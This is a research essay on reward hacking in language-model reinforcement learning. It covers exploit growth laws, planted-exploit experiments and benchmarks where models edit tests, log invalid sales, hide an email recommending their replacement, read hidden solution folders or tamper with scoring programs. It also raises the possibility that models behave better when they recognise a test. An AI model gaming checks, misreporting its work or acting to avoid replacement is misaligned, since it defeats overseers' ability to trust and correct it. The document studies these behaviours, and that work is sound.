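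dρ/dt = (w/β) · ρ(1 − ρ)

where w is the weight that the training algorithm gives to the prompt and β is the strength of a penalty on large updates. If w is constant, this is the same as the log-odds rising by w/β per unit of time. When an exploit is the only way to earn the reward, the success rate is also the exploit rate.

With invented values of p = 0.1% and s = 0.2, the law gives the following exploit rates.

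| Step | Log-odds | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10 | −4.9 | 0.7% |
| 20 | −2.9 | 5% |
| 30 | −0.9 | 29% |
| 40 | 1.1 | 75% |
| 50 | 3.1 | 96% |

The middle column rises by exactly 2 every ten steps, with no special change at step 20 or step 30. The right-hand column shows almost nothing for 20 steps and then a rapid takeover, once the exploit is common enough to notice.

The rise from 10% to 90% takes 4.4/s steps, here 22, however rare the exploit was at first. Rarity only delays the start of the rise, by 2.3/s steps (about 12 here) for each tenfold reduction in p. Contaminated fine-tuning data that raised p from 0.001% to 1% would bring the rise forward by about 35 steps.

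An exploit can look sudden during a run whose overall performance improves smoothly, because the exploit rises over a smaller increase in compute. Here it goes from 10% to 90% between about step 24 and step 46, which is just under one doubling of compute (1.9-fold). The pass rate in ScaleRL needs more than three doublings.

### Testing the law on a planted exploit

A real exploit is hard to track because researchers may not recognise every case of it. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a report from the AI company Prime Intellect, avoids this problem by planting a known exploit. The researchers asked Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, for a story about an ancient forest, and added a hidden reward whenever the story contained a particular word that the prompt never mentioned. They trained the model for 100 steps with 128 rollouts per step, and repeated the experiment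 with different words.

The word "whisper" already appeared in 84% of stories before training. The other five started below half, so they can be used to test the law. "Forgotten" took 11 steps to reach half of all rollouts, which gives s = 0.224, and "midnight" took 18, which gives s = 0.230. The last column uses the average of the two, 0.227.

| Word | Initial rate | Expected uses in the first batch | Steps to reach half | Steps according to the law |
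|---|---|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 | 11 (used to fit s) |
| midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 | 18 (used to fit s) |
| ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 | 24 |
| copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 | 25 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | More than 100 | 28 |

The law fits the two more common words with almost the same value of s, but fails badly for the three rare ones. "Tuesday" appeared in 47.7% of stories at step 100, and its share was still rising.

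The third column suggests why. The law assumes that every step strengthens the exploit, but a step can do so only if at least one rollout uses it. At the initial rates, a batch of 128 has an 87% chance of containing "midnight", a 33% chance of containing "copper" and an 18% chance of containing "Tuesday". Heckel and colleagues similarly note that when the success rate ρ is far below 1/M, where M is the number of rollouts, only about one batch in 1/(Mρ) contains a success.

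A simple correction lets the log-odds rise at the full rate s only in steps whose batch contains the word. The expected times then become about 27 steps for "ocean", 31 for "copper" and 44 for "Tuesday". The correction closes less than half of each gap.

Part of the remaining gap may arise because a batch with one use of the word pushes the policy less than a batch with ten. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that under GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, the expected push from a successful response is proportional to how often the policy already produces that response. The proof concerns correct answers, but its algebra depends only on the reward, so the result should hold for exploits too. The result also implies that if a model has two equally rewarded exploits, the one it uses more at the start will tend to crowd out the other.

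Besides rarity, the words differ in how easily they fit into a forest story. "Copper" fits easily, for instance as a copper key, and rewarding it hardly changed the other words in the stories. "Tuesday" does not fit, so the model had to write a different kind of story to include it, and nine other tracked words rose or fell in frequency by more than five percentage points. A word that requires so much change to the story may have a smaller s from the start.

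Finally, the initial rates of the rare words are uncertain. All six rates in the experiment are whole multiples of 1/640, which suggests that they come from a sample of 640 stories, only one of which contained "Tuesday". One in 640 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.004% and 0.9%. The post also gives only one run per word, but in *SimHack* the onset step varied across repeated runs of the same recipe, and it also changed with the number of rollouts and the learning rate.

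In a finite run, an exploit can be so rare that it will almost certainly not take off. A run of 100 steps has only 12,800 rollouts, so an exploit with a frequency of one in a million would have about a 1% chance of appearing even once. Prime Intellect concludes that rarity slows an exploit's takeoff but never prevents it, which is right for exploits that appear occasionally, as "Tuesday" did, but not for ones this rare.

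That level is lower in frontier training. With 25,000 rollouts per step, as in *MiMo-V2.6*, an exploit as rare as "Tuesday" would appear about 39 times per step if it worked on every task. If it worked on only 1% of the tasks, the expected number would drop to 0.4, the same as for "copper". The number of rollouts on tasks where the exploit works is what matters, so the size of the whole batch can be misleading.

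Step counts do not carry over between such runs either. Prime Intellect used a learning rate of 0.0001, which is 200 times the rate in Khatri and colleagues' standard setup. An exploit that takes 18 steps in the small experiment could take far more in another run, even if it starts at the same frequency.

### Three phases

In another set of experiments, the model had to write short texts under strict rules, such as using exactly five sentences and no commas, and the planted word was "silver". Prime Intellect describes three phases in the runs that hacked:

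- In the baseline phase, the word hardly ever appears, so the hidden reward is the same for almost every rollout and has no effect on training.
- In the ramp, the word goes from near zero to about half of the rollouts in roughly 20 steps.
- After liftoff, the word stays above half, and eventually nearly every rollout contains it.

The hidden reward varied most between rollouts within two steps of liftoff, when the word appeared in 34% to 58% of them. This is expected, because a reward that a share p of rollouts receives has a variance of p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. The peak is therefore not evidence of a separate event inside the model.

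The ramp's length also matches constant growth, which takes 20 steps to go from 1% to 50% at s = 0.227. The task and the word were different here, so the close agreement is partly luck, but the growth law is enough to explain the ramp.

### Competition from the honest task

An exploit spreads faster when the model has little to learn from the honest task. Prime Intellect kept the prompt and the hidden reward for "silver" the same and changed only how the visible rules counted towards the reward.

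| How the visible rules counted | Visible reward during training | Steps until half of rollouts used "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Every rule must hold at once | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all the rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

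Training updates depend on differences in reward between rollouts. If all rollouts fail the visible task, or all pass it, only the hidden reward still distinguishes them. Khatri and colleagues drop prompts whose rollouts all earn the same reward because these prompts contribute nothing to the update.

GRPO can reinforce a rare exploit especially strongly on hard tasks, because it scores each rollout by subtracting the prompt's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If 8 of 16 rollouts pass, each passing rollout gets a score of 1, whereas a single rollout that passes, perhaps by cheating, gets 3.9.

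The researchers tried to block the exploit by adding a rule against the letter "v", which "silver" contains, but this backfired for a related reason. So many other words contain "v" that the visible reward stopped improving, and the model learned to earn the hidden reward anyway. Task difficulty changed the exploit's onset by a factor of two, but in all five versions in the table the exploit reached half of the rollouts within 77 steps.

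Prime Intellect also compared models with 1 and 3 billion parameters under three prompts. With no extra instruction, the exploit took off at step 64 in the smaller model and step 66 in the larger one. With an instruction not to write about metals, it took off sooner in both, at steps 41 and 53. With permission to optimise for any scoring pattern, it took off at step 51 in the smaller model and not at all within 100 steps in the larger one.

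The researchers suggest that the larger model had more to gain from the visible task. The evidence that size matters is weak, because each combination was run only once and the models barely differed under the plain prompt. Still, a graph of the final exploit rates under the permissive prompt would show a threshold between 1 and 3 billion parameters, with the smaller model on the hacking side. A longer run might have removed that threshold.

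### Growth that feeds on itself

The constant s is a simplification even when every batch contains the exploit. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, divide a model's answers into correct ones, hacks that the checker accepts, and answers it rejects. They then work out how the log-odds of a hack against a correct answer change under idealised training with a fixed checker:

rate of change = a(1 − a) · (L + qD)

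Here a is the share of answers that the checker accepts, and q is the share of accepted answers that are hacks. D, which is never negative, measures how much the changes to the model that favour hacks differ from those that favour correct answers. L, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, measures whether learning to give correct answers instead of rejected ones also makes hacks more likely relative to correct answers. L is negative when, for example, practice at the real task helps honest work more than cheating.

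The term qD grows with the share of hacks, q, so hacking can speed up its own growth. If L is negative, there is a tipping point. With invented values of D = 1 and L = −0.1, it is at q = 10%, so the share of hacks would shrink in a run that starts at 9% and grow in one that starts at 11%. Moya and colleagues stress that L and D change as the model learns, so the tipping point can move during training.

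A growing share of hacks does not always lower the true reward. If the share of accepted answers rises from 50% to 60% while the hacked share of accepted answers rises from 10% to 40%, the share of correct answers falls from 45% to 36%, even though the proxy reward rises. If the hacked share rises only to 20%, the share of correct answers increases to 48%. A steep rise in the exploit rate is therefore not enough to establish a threshold.

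### Why a fast rise is not the simulators' threshold

Reward commonly rises fast during a run, often for reasons unrelated to cheating. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes models that earned almost no reward on hard programming problems for a long time and then quickly learned to solve them. This happened in two model families, with 4 and 14 billion parameters, and on quite different kinds of problem. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that a similar plateau and jump can occur in a simplified model of training when each new level of task is much harder than the last.

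Hacking does not always appear quickly, either. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reproduces six cases in which a model learns to exploit a biased grader. Each bias took hold gradually, so the paper gives its onset as a range of steps, and the timing differed greatly between biases.

The simulators' thresholds appeared between separately trained agents, which is a different phenomenon from the growth law's description of one model over time. Under the growth law, the exploit becomes dominant in every run if training lasts long enough, and the initial frequency and growth rate determine only when this happens.

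Stopping every run at the same step could still make fast growth during a run look like a size threshold, as with the skills of the Pythia models. Suppose an exploit starts at a rate of 0.1% and every network trains for 100 steps. The exploit rate ends at 10% in a network with s = 0.047 and at 90% in one with s = 0.091. If s increased by a quarter with each doubling of network size (another invented figure), the final rate would rise from 10% to 90% over about three doublings. On a graph that covers 7 to 13 doublings, as the simulator sweeps did, this could look like an abrupt change caused by capacity.

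Longer training would distinguish the two explanations. In this example, ten times as many steps would move the threshold down by about ten doublings of network size. If small networks cannot represent the exploit, the threshold should not move. Pan and colleagues varied training time only in Atari, so their experiments do not show whether the small traffic networks would eventually have learned to block the ramp.

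The gradual change in the Atari result also fits this picture, because the proxy there gave too little weight to smooth movement, and a plane can become slightly more jerky with each update. Including "Tuesday" in a story or rewriting a test is all-or-nothing, so longer training can only change how often it happens. In language models, the closest equivalent of jerky flying is a fault that comes in degrees, such as padding answers because a grader favours length, and longer training should gradually make such a fault worse.

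When each rollout either uses an exploit or doesn't, experimenters can check for a qualitative change by plotting the log-odds of exploit use, rather than the exploit rate, against training steps. If the odds grow at a constant rate, the plot is a straight line, however sudden the takeover looks on a graph of the exploit rate. A bend means that the growth rate has changed, because the exploit has started to appear in every batch, the model has stopped improving at the honest task, or it has found a better version of the exploit.

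## Comparing models that had more or less reinforcement learning

An experimenter needs rollouts from throughout a training run to plot an exploit's log-odds against training steps. Developers of frontier models rarely release these, so outsiders usually have to work with finished models. Outsiders can compare a model that had a lot of reinforcement learning with one that had little or none, but the two models often differ in other ways.

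### Four models before and after reinforcement learning

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. It defines specification gaming as an action that scores highly but that a model's developers or users did not intend. It tests finished models, which learn nothing during the tests, so any tendency to use an exploit must already be present. Most of the exploits take little skill, so weak and strong models can take the same tests.

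| Setting | What counts as an exploit |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding a feedback link from angry customers more often than from friendly ones |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends replacing the assistant more often than a similar email about another tool |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by logging an invalid sale |
| Multiple choice, revealed score | Choosing a wrong answer that the prompt says will score highly |
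| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choosing a misaligned action that earns a high reward |
| Data entry (coding) | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Easy programming problems (coding) | Submitting code that passes every test, including one that is wrong |
| Hard programming problems (coding) | The same, on harder problems |

In the customer service and email settings, the exploit rate is a difference between two conditions, with negative differences counted as zero. A model with no bias can therefore show a small positive rate by chance. The sales results come from 100 runs of a single prompt, so they may depend on the details of that prompt.

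All the frontier models used exploits in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. To study the effect of reinforcement learning, the researchers then tested four pairs of models with downloadable weights. In three pairs, reinforcement learning had turned an ordinary model into a reasoning model: Qwen 2.5 32B became QwQ-32B, DeepSeek V3 became R1, and Mistral Medium 3 became Magistral 1.2. The fourth pair was Olmo 3 32B before and after a combination of preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

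The exploit rate rose in all four pairs, by 32% in the Olmo pair, 56% in the DeepSeek pair, and between 56% and 170% in the other two. The Olmo pair may show the smallest rise because its earlier version had already learned to imitate answers written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. That version could have picked up some of those models' habits before its own reinforcement learning began, much as the models in *Countdown-Code* picked up cheating from o4-mini.

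The exploit rate, averaged across the pairs, rose in all but one setting. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Every reasoning model's reinforcement learning included coding and mathematics, so the models may have encountered similar exploits during that training.

These percentages are relative increases, so they depend heavily on the starting rate. A rise from 5% to 20% is a 300% increase, while a rise from 40% to 57% is an increase of about 43% but adds more percentage points. In the Reward Hacking Benchmark, which tests models that use tools, a pair of DeepSeek models had exploit rates of 0.6% and 13.9%, a 23-fold difference, or about 13 percentage points.

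Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not determine how much of the increase came from exploits that training had rewarded, and how much from the style of reasoning that reinforcement learning teaches. They had no access to the frontier models' training environments or rollouts. They do note that Anthropic attributed Claude Sonnet 3.7's habit of writing code to fit particular tests partly to training that rewarded it.

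### Why a before-and-after pair cannot reveal a threshold

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues leave open whether exploit rates rise smoothly during training or jump at certain points. Comparing a model before and after training gives only the rates at the start and end of a run, and the rate could have changed in very different ways in between. The following invented runs all start at 10% and end at 27%, a relative increase of 170%.

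| Step | Constant growth in log-odds | Sudden jump | Early peak, then decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 250 | 13% | 10% | 45% |
| 500 | 17% | 10% | 40% |
| 750 | 21% | 27% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 27% | 27% | 27% |

Averaging over settings hides even more, including a complete change of behaviour in one setting. If a model switched from never to always using the exploit in one of eight settings and did not change in the others, its average exploit rate would rise by 12.5 percentage points. A rise from 12.5% to 25% would be a relative increase of 100%, which is well within the observed range.

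An experimenter could distinguish these histories by running the eight settings on copies of a model saved throughout its reinforcement learning. Even if the results showed a clear jump, confirming a size threshold like the one in the highway merge would require repeating the run at several model sizes.

### More reasoning at test time

Developers can also let a trained model reason for longer before it answers. This adds computation without changing the model's parameters, so it does not correspond to longer training in the simulators. Longer reasoning could make a model reconsider taking a shortcut, but it could also help the model find one.

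Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort in six models. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort was 2,480 tokens of reasoning and high effort was 16,000, which is 2.7 doublings more. All six models had a higher average exploit rate at high effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's models.

The details are less consistent, since every model used exploits less often at high effort in at least one setting. In the sales setting, more reasoning reduced the exploit rate of the Claude models but increased that of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two Claude models had their highest exploit rates, or tied for the highest, with reasoning turned off. A little reasoning apparently made these models use exploits less often, and more reasoning partly reversed that effect.

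### Stronger models and hidden tests

In the results of *SpecBench*, a set of 30 large programming tasks, more capable models seem to cheat less, although one might expect the opposite if reinforcement learning makes exploits more common. The agent can see tests that check each feature separately, while hidden tests check whether the features work together. For a database, a visible test might check whether the program can join two tables, and a hidden one might combine joining, grouping and filtering in a single query. The benchmark measures reward hacking as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

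Models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores. But nearly all the models passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap is roughly 100% minus the hidden test score. A smaller gap therefore means little more than that stronger models write better software. A program can fail the hidden tests because the agent cheated, or because the agent made an honest attempt but never got the parts to work together. *SpecBench* contains examples of both, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that cheated by looking up memorised test inputs in a table.

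The gap at the 90th percentile also grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. But length explained only about a fifth of the variation, and some short tasks were difficult too. In the crossing model, a longer task makes honest work less likely to succeed, so a shortcut can become the better option even if the agent doesn't change.

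The experiments also let agents revise their programs repeatedly, guided by the visible tests. More revision did not reliably close the gap, and the worst gaps often grew. An agent can therefore over-optimise a proxy even when its parameters are fixed.

### Cheating in current models

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports cheating rates across 25 scenarios ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, and several models with downloadable weights were among the worst.

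Even at the lowest rate, a 0.8% chance of cheating at each opportunity, an agent that meets 100 independent opportunities has a 55% chance of cheating at least once. At 4.1%, the chance is 98%. Gray Swan makes a similar point, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, and recommends aiming for a rate very close to 0%.

Gray Swan also says that models often learn to cheat in training. The most capable models have probably had a lot of reinforcement learning, yet some of them cheat the least. This doesn't necessarily contradict the rise that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found, because training can change several things that affect an exploit rate, with some changes raising it and others lowering it.

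### Ability, inclination and later training

A model uses an exploit only if it is both able and inclined to. Developers can train it further to avoid exploits. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the exploit rate could rise after one stage of training and fall after another.

| Stage | Attempts where the model could use an exploit | Share of those where it does | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
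| Before reinforcement learning | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| After further training against exploits | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |

From the first row to the second, ability and inclination both double, so the exploit rate quadruples, which is about the average increase in the coding settings. In the last row, the model is most able to use exploits but rarely does.

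The tests of model pairs give some evidence that reinforcement learning increases ability. Before this training, the models often didn't get far enough in complicated settings, such as data entry, to be able to cheat. Afterwards, they also mentioned more often that they could score well without doing the task. They may have noticed this more often, or only said so more often.

A model's inclination to hack is easier to isolate by changing the prompt, which leaves the model's skills the same. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told frontier models not to use the specific exploit, the exploit rate in the sales setting fell to nearly zero. In data entry, telling the models to skip a task they couldn't complete was enough to bring the cheating rate below 3% for all of them except Grok, at 7%. Neither kind of instruction worked as well on the programming problems. EleutherAI also compared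 two models that were similarly able to hack but differed about fivefold in how often they did so without being asked, which shows that inclination can vary separately from ability.

The effect of later training is harder for outsiders to establish. Known methods for reducing reward hacking include repairing flawed environments as exploits come to light and giving automated judges more detailed criteria. Gray Swan's results do not show which of these methods OpenAI or Anthropic used, or how much of the difference between developers the methods explain. A model could also have a low rate of reward hacking because it recognises tests and behaves better in them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues rarely saw models mention that they might be in a test, but a model could suspect this without mentioning it.

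Plotting the exploit rates of finished models against the amount of reinforcement learning they had can be misleading. If a developer began training against exploits between two releases, the graph would show an abrupt drop unrelated to the amount of reinforcement learning. A steep rise could likewise come from a new set of badly checked tasks.

### Why total compute is a poor scale for comparison

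Such a graph also needs a sensible horizontal axis. Total training compute would work poorly because reinforcement learning barely increases it. By Khatri and colleagues' figures, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, which adds only about 0.05 doublings to the total.

Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, has a similar problem. Pachocki (2026) proposed it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a basis for limits that AI companies could share. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pointing out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. He compared the loss of several models with their scores on an internal index that combines many tests of ability. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the figures for OpenAI's models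 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best but scores well below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the companies measure loss on different datasets and that the capability tests used different configurations, so comparisons within one company are more reliable.

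GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are close to the series of models that a study of reward hacking would need, because they have nearly the same pretraining loss but different amounts of reinforcement learning (RL). From o1 to o3, RL compute grew more than tenfold and the capability score rose by 6.5 points. Running the same exploit tests on all three would be more informative than comparing models from different companies, but it would not fully isolate the effect of RL. Models with equal pretraining loss can start RL with different policies, and OpenAI may also have changed its reward checks.

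Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and credited rapid improvements in algorithms. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, if two models were trained two years apart with the same compute, the later one would be as capable as if the earlier one had been trained with 36 times as much.

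Anthropic's safety tests show how hard it is to isolate one reason why models' scores differ. IT之家 reports that an automated misalignment score fell as pretrained models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The score covers more than reward hacking, and Kaplan cautions that models' growing awareness of being tested complicates the trend.

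### How much laboratories spend on reinforcement learning

Anthropic has disclosed that most 2026 Claude models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, but it gives no separate figure for RL. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that, as Anthropic has clarified, this total includes RL, so RL compute for those models must also be below that limit. A commenter there adds that the disclosure covers only "most" models, so the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

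The next table compares this limit with published runs. It assumes that a GPU performs 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour, so the first two rows are rough conversions. The last two rows describe a hypothetical model that used exactly 10²⁶ operations in total.

| Reinforcement learning run | Approximate operations |
|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues' longest run (100,000 GPU-hours) | 10²³ |
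| *MiMo-V2.6* ($2.6 million) | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Hypothetical model, RL at 3.75% of pretraining compute | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Hypothetical model, RL equal to pretraining compute | 5 × 10²⁵ |

The hypothetical model's RL compute is 1 to 5 doublings above that of *MiMo-V2.6* and 5 to 9 doublings above that of Khatri and colleagues' run. An exploit that first appeared at a compute level between *MiMo-V2.6*'s and the hypothetical model's would be missing from both smaller runs.

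METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has seen more precise figures. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic gave METR's staff data on reinforcement learning and on the compute used in each area of training. Anthropic then redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR explains in a report that uncutnews.ch reprinted in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

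Other public evidence shows how much reinforcement learning matters, but not how much compute it uses. OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, concludes from this that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. Pretraining has improved again since GPT-5.3. Reinforcement learning's share of compute may therefore have both risen and fallen within a few years, so ratios from older models are a poor guide to newer ones.

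Even an exact figure for RL compute would not show what the model had trained on. The Atari agent played the same game with the same reward however long it trained. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the company's evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. A developer that doubles its RL compute may also add environments, some with exploits that the earlier model had no chance to learn.

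## Matching action resolution to tools and permissions

A developer who adds training environments may also give the model new tools, such as a shell for running commands or a web browser, and new permissions, such as write access to more files. These additions resemble the finer control that Pan and colleagues gave their traffic agents, because both enlarge the set of possible policies. However, finer control fills in a range of actions the agent already has, while a new tool or permission adds new kinds of action.

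### Refining a range of actions and adding to it

As an invented example, suppose a car can accelerate at anything from −3 to 3 metres per second squared, and the simulator rounds each choice to the nearest multiple of 0.5. The car then has 13 possible actions. Halving the step to 0.25 gives it 25, but the 12 new actions are close to things the car could already do. Each is 0.25 away from an old action, so choosing it instead for one second changes the car's final speed by only 0.25 metres per second. Such differences can add up over a journey, and in the traffic simulator the true reward did fall as actions became finer.

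Without permission to edit a test file, a coding agent can write better or worse programs, but none of them alters the test. In the crossing model, an exploit that the environment blocks has a rate of zero, however much reward it would earn. If a model has already learned an exploit that would earn 2.2T more reward than honest work, granting the permission raises its exploit rate from 0% to 90% without changing the model.

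The permission is either on or off, so any effect it has looks like a step, and a jump like this is not evidence of a threshold. Giving access to more and more files would not solve the problem. The exploit would appear whenever the test file was added, so the apparent threshold would depend on the order of the files.

Refining the action grid can also add a new kind of action if the old grid was too coarse to include it. With a rounding step of 8, every acceleration the car chose would round to 0, so it could neither speed up nor brake. With a step of 4, choices above 2 or below −2 would round to 4 or −4, so it could do both.

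Rounding and tools both act outside the network. The traffic simulator rounds the network's numerical output. A language model with a shell still produces tokens, and the surrounding software runs some of them as commands. But Pan and colleagues trained agents at different resolutions, whereas most experiments with language models change the permissions of a model that has already been trained. Those experiments show how a fixed policy uses its access, but not what the model would learn from training with that access.

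### Closer counterparts to finer control

Computer-use agents, which operate a screen with a pointer and keyboard, offer a closer match. In *SCALECUA* (2026), the model picks a point on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, and software rescales it to a 1,280 by 800 pixel screen, so neighbouring points are 1.28 pixels apart horizontally and 0.8 vertically. An experimenter could make this grid coarser, much as the traffic simulator rounds accelerations. On a 100 by 100 grid, the points would be 12.8 and 8 pixels apart, close enough to hit most buttons. On a 10 by 10 grid, they would be 128 and 80 pixels apart, and many buttons would fall between them. Even here, a slightly finer grid can let the model click a new button and so take an action it couldn't take before.

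The system in *Towards General Computer Control with Hierarchical Agents and Multi-Level Action Spaces* (2025) would allow changes to both the precision of actions and the kinds of action available. Its agent chooses one of 9 screen regions, one of 9 smaller areas and one of 8 mouse actions, giving 648 combinations. Removing the smaller areas would leave 72 coarser mouse actions, while removing the 78 keyboard shortcuts would take away a different kind of action. No published experiment seems to vary pointer precision in this way and measure reward hacking.

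Finer control does not always make an agent stronger. *Growing Q-Networks* (Seyde, Werner and colleagues, 2024) notes that policies that only apply full force in one direction or the other often perform as well as smooth ones, unless the reward penalises large actions. Its method starts with a coarse set of actions and refines it during training. *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (2026) gives an example in which the number of options grows from 2 to 3, 5 and then 9 as progress stalls.

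Coarse actions help an agent explore. *Growing Action Spaces* (2019) tested gradually refining coarse actions on two classic control problems, splitting each action into one with the same force and one with half the force. Without this gradual refinement, an agent could settle on using as little force as possible and never find the goal. Finer actions can therefore reduce optimisation power by making good policies harder to find.

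The number of actions per task is another possible counterpart to action resolution. Pan and colleagues give the example of a car that corrects its course every millisecond instead of every second. For a language model, extra actions can allow longer exploits. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, several attempted exploits took more than 30 steps, so a tight limit on actions would have ruled them out. Agents attempted exploits in 15 of the 20 audited tasks, although no attempt earned a reward. The attempts used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task.

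*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured the effect of extra attempts. It changed the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification, so that a model could pass only by cheating. Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% on one set of tasks, and the pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%. Each failed submission also showed the model which tests had failed, so the extra attempts added information as well as actions.

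The same study includes what may be the best available counterpart to refinement. On tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, the simple setup let models run shell commands, and the fuller setup added tools for running Python, editing text and thinking. A shell can already run Python and edit files, so the new tools mostly made existing actions easier. Cheating still rose, as did honest performance. Zhong and colleagues suspect this happened because developers mostly train models in setups with such tools. The experiment compared only two setups, so it cannot show whether the increase is gradual or sudden.

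Training can also change how often a model uses a tool while its permissions stay the same. The agent in *OS-Helix* (2026) can click on a screen or run code. After supervised fine-tuning, 27.9% of its actions ran code. One form of reinforcement learning raised this share to 40.0% and made the agent less successful, while another lowered it slightly to 26.1% and made the agent more successful. Experimenters should therefore check whether a model can use a tool and measure how often it does.

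### Changing permissions and keeping the model fixed

When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, models cheated less and still did well on the original tasks. The change worked especially well on Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. In one set of tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited tests in more than 79% of their successful cheats. GPT-5 and o3 did this too, but they also wrote code for specific tests, returned objects that counted as equal to anything, and tracked earlier calls to give different answers to the same input. Read-only tests block only test editing, so the effect of a permission depends on which exploits a model uses.

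In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) controlled two permissions separately. Their agents had to improve small machine learning models, and could cheat by editing the program that scored the results or by training on the test data. A scripted attacker succeeded in every episode unless the researchers blocked both routes, and then it never succeeded.

They also tested two agent designs without instructions to cheat, running each with two small language models. The agents tampered with the scoring program in 50% of episodes and never tried to use the test data. Scoring each episode with an untouched copy of the program reduced successful tampering to zero but raised the median running time by about 25% to 31%. The tampering rate was 50% for both language models, which may mean that one agent design always edited the program and the other never did. If so, the 50% reflects the mix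 of designs more than any model's tendency to tamper.

Instructions restrict a model less reliably than permissions do. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) added a folder containing the solution and the tests to each of 89 command-line tasks. With no warning in the prompt, gpt-5.6-sol opened these files in 34.5% of tasks and gemini-3.1-pro in 47.7%. When the prompt told the models not to read the folder, the rates fell to 0% and 16.3%. In one task, glm-5.2 reasoned that it could still run the files because the prompt only banned reading them, whereas removing the folder would have prevented both.

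Restricting permissions has drawbacks. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) acknowledges that reward hacking is easier for agents with full administrator rights, but recommends unrestricted access because working around permissions makes a task harder in uninteresting ways. Researchers may also grant access in order to study hacking. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, for example, the models could edit the program that evaluated them. The paper notes that restricting permissions on the tests would generally be simpler than its own remedy, which intervenes on the model's internal representations.

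### Internet access and measured performance

A single permission can noticeably affect a model's benchmark performance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reports that the company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and that blocking Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, reduced the models' performance by about 15%.

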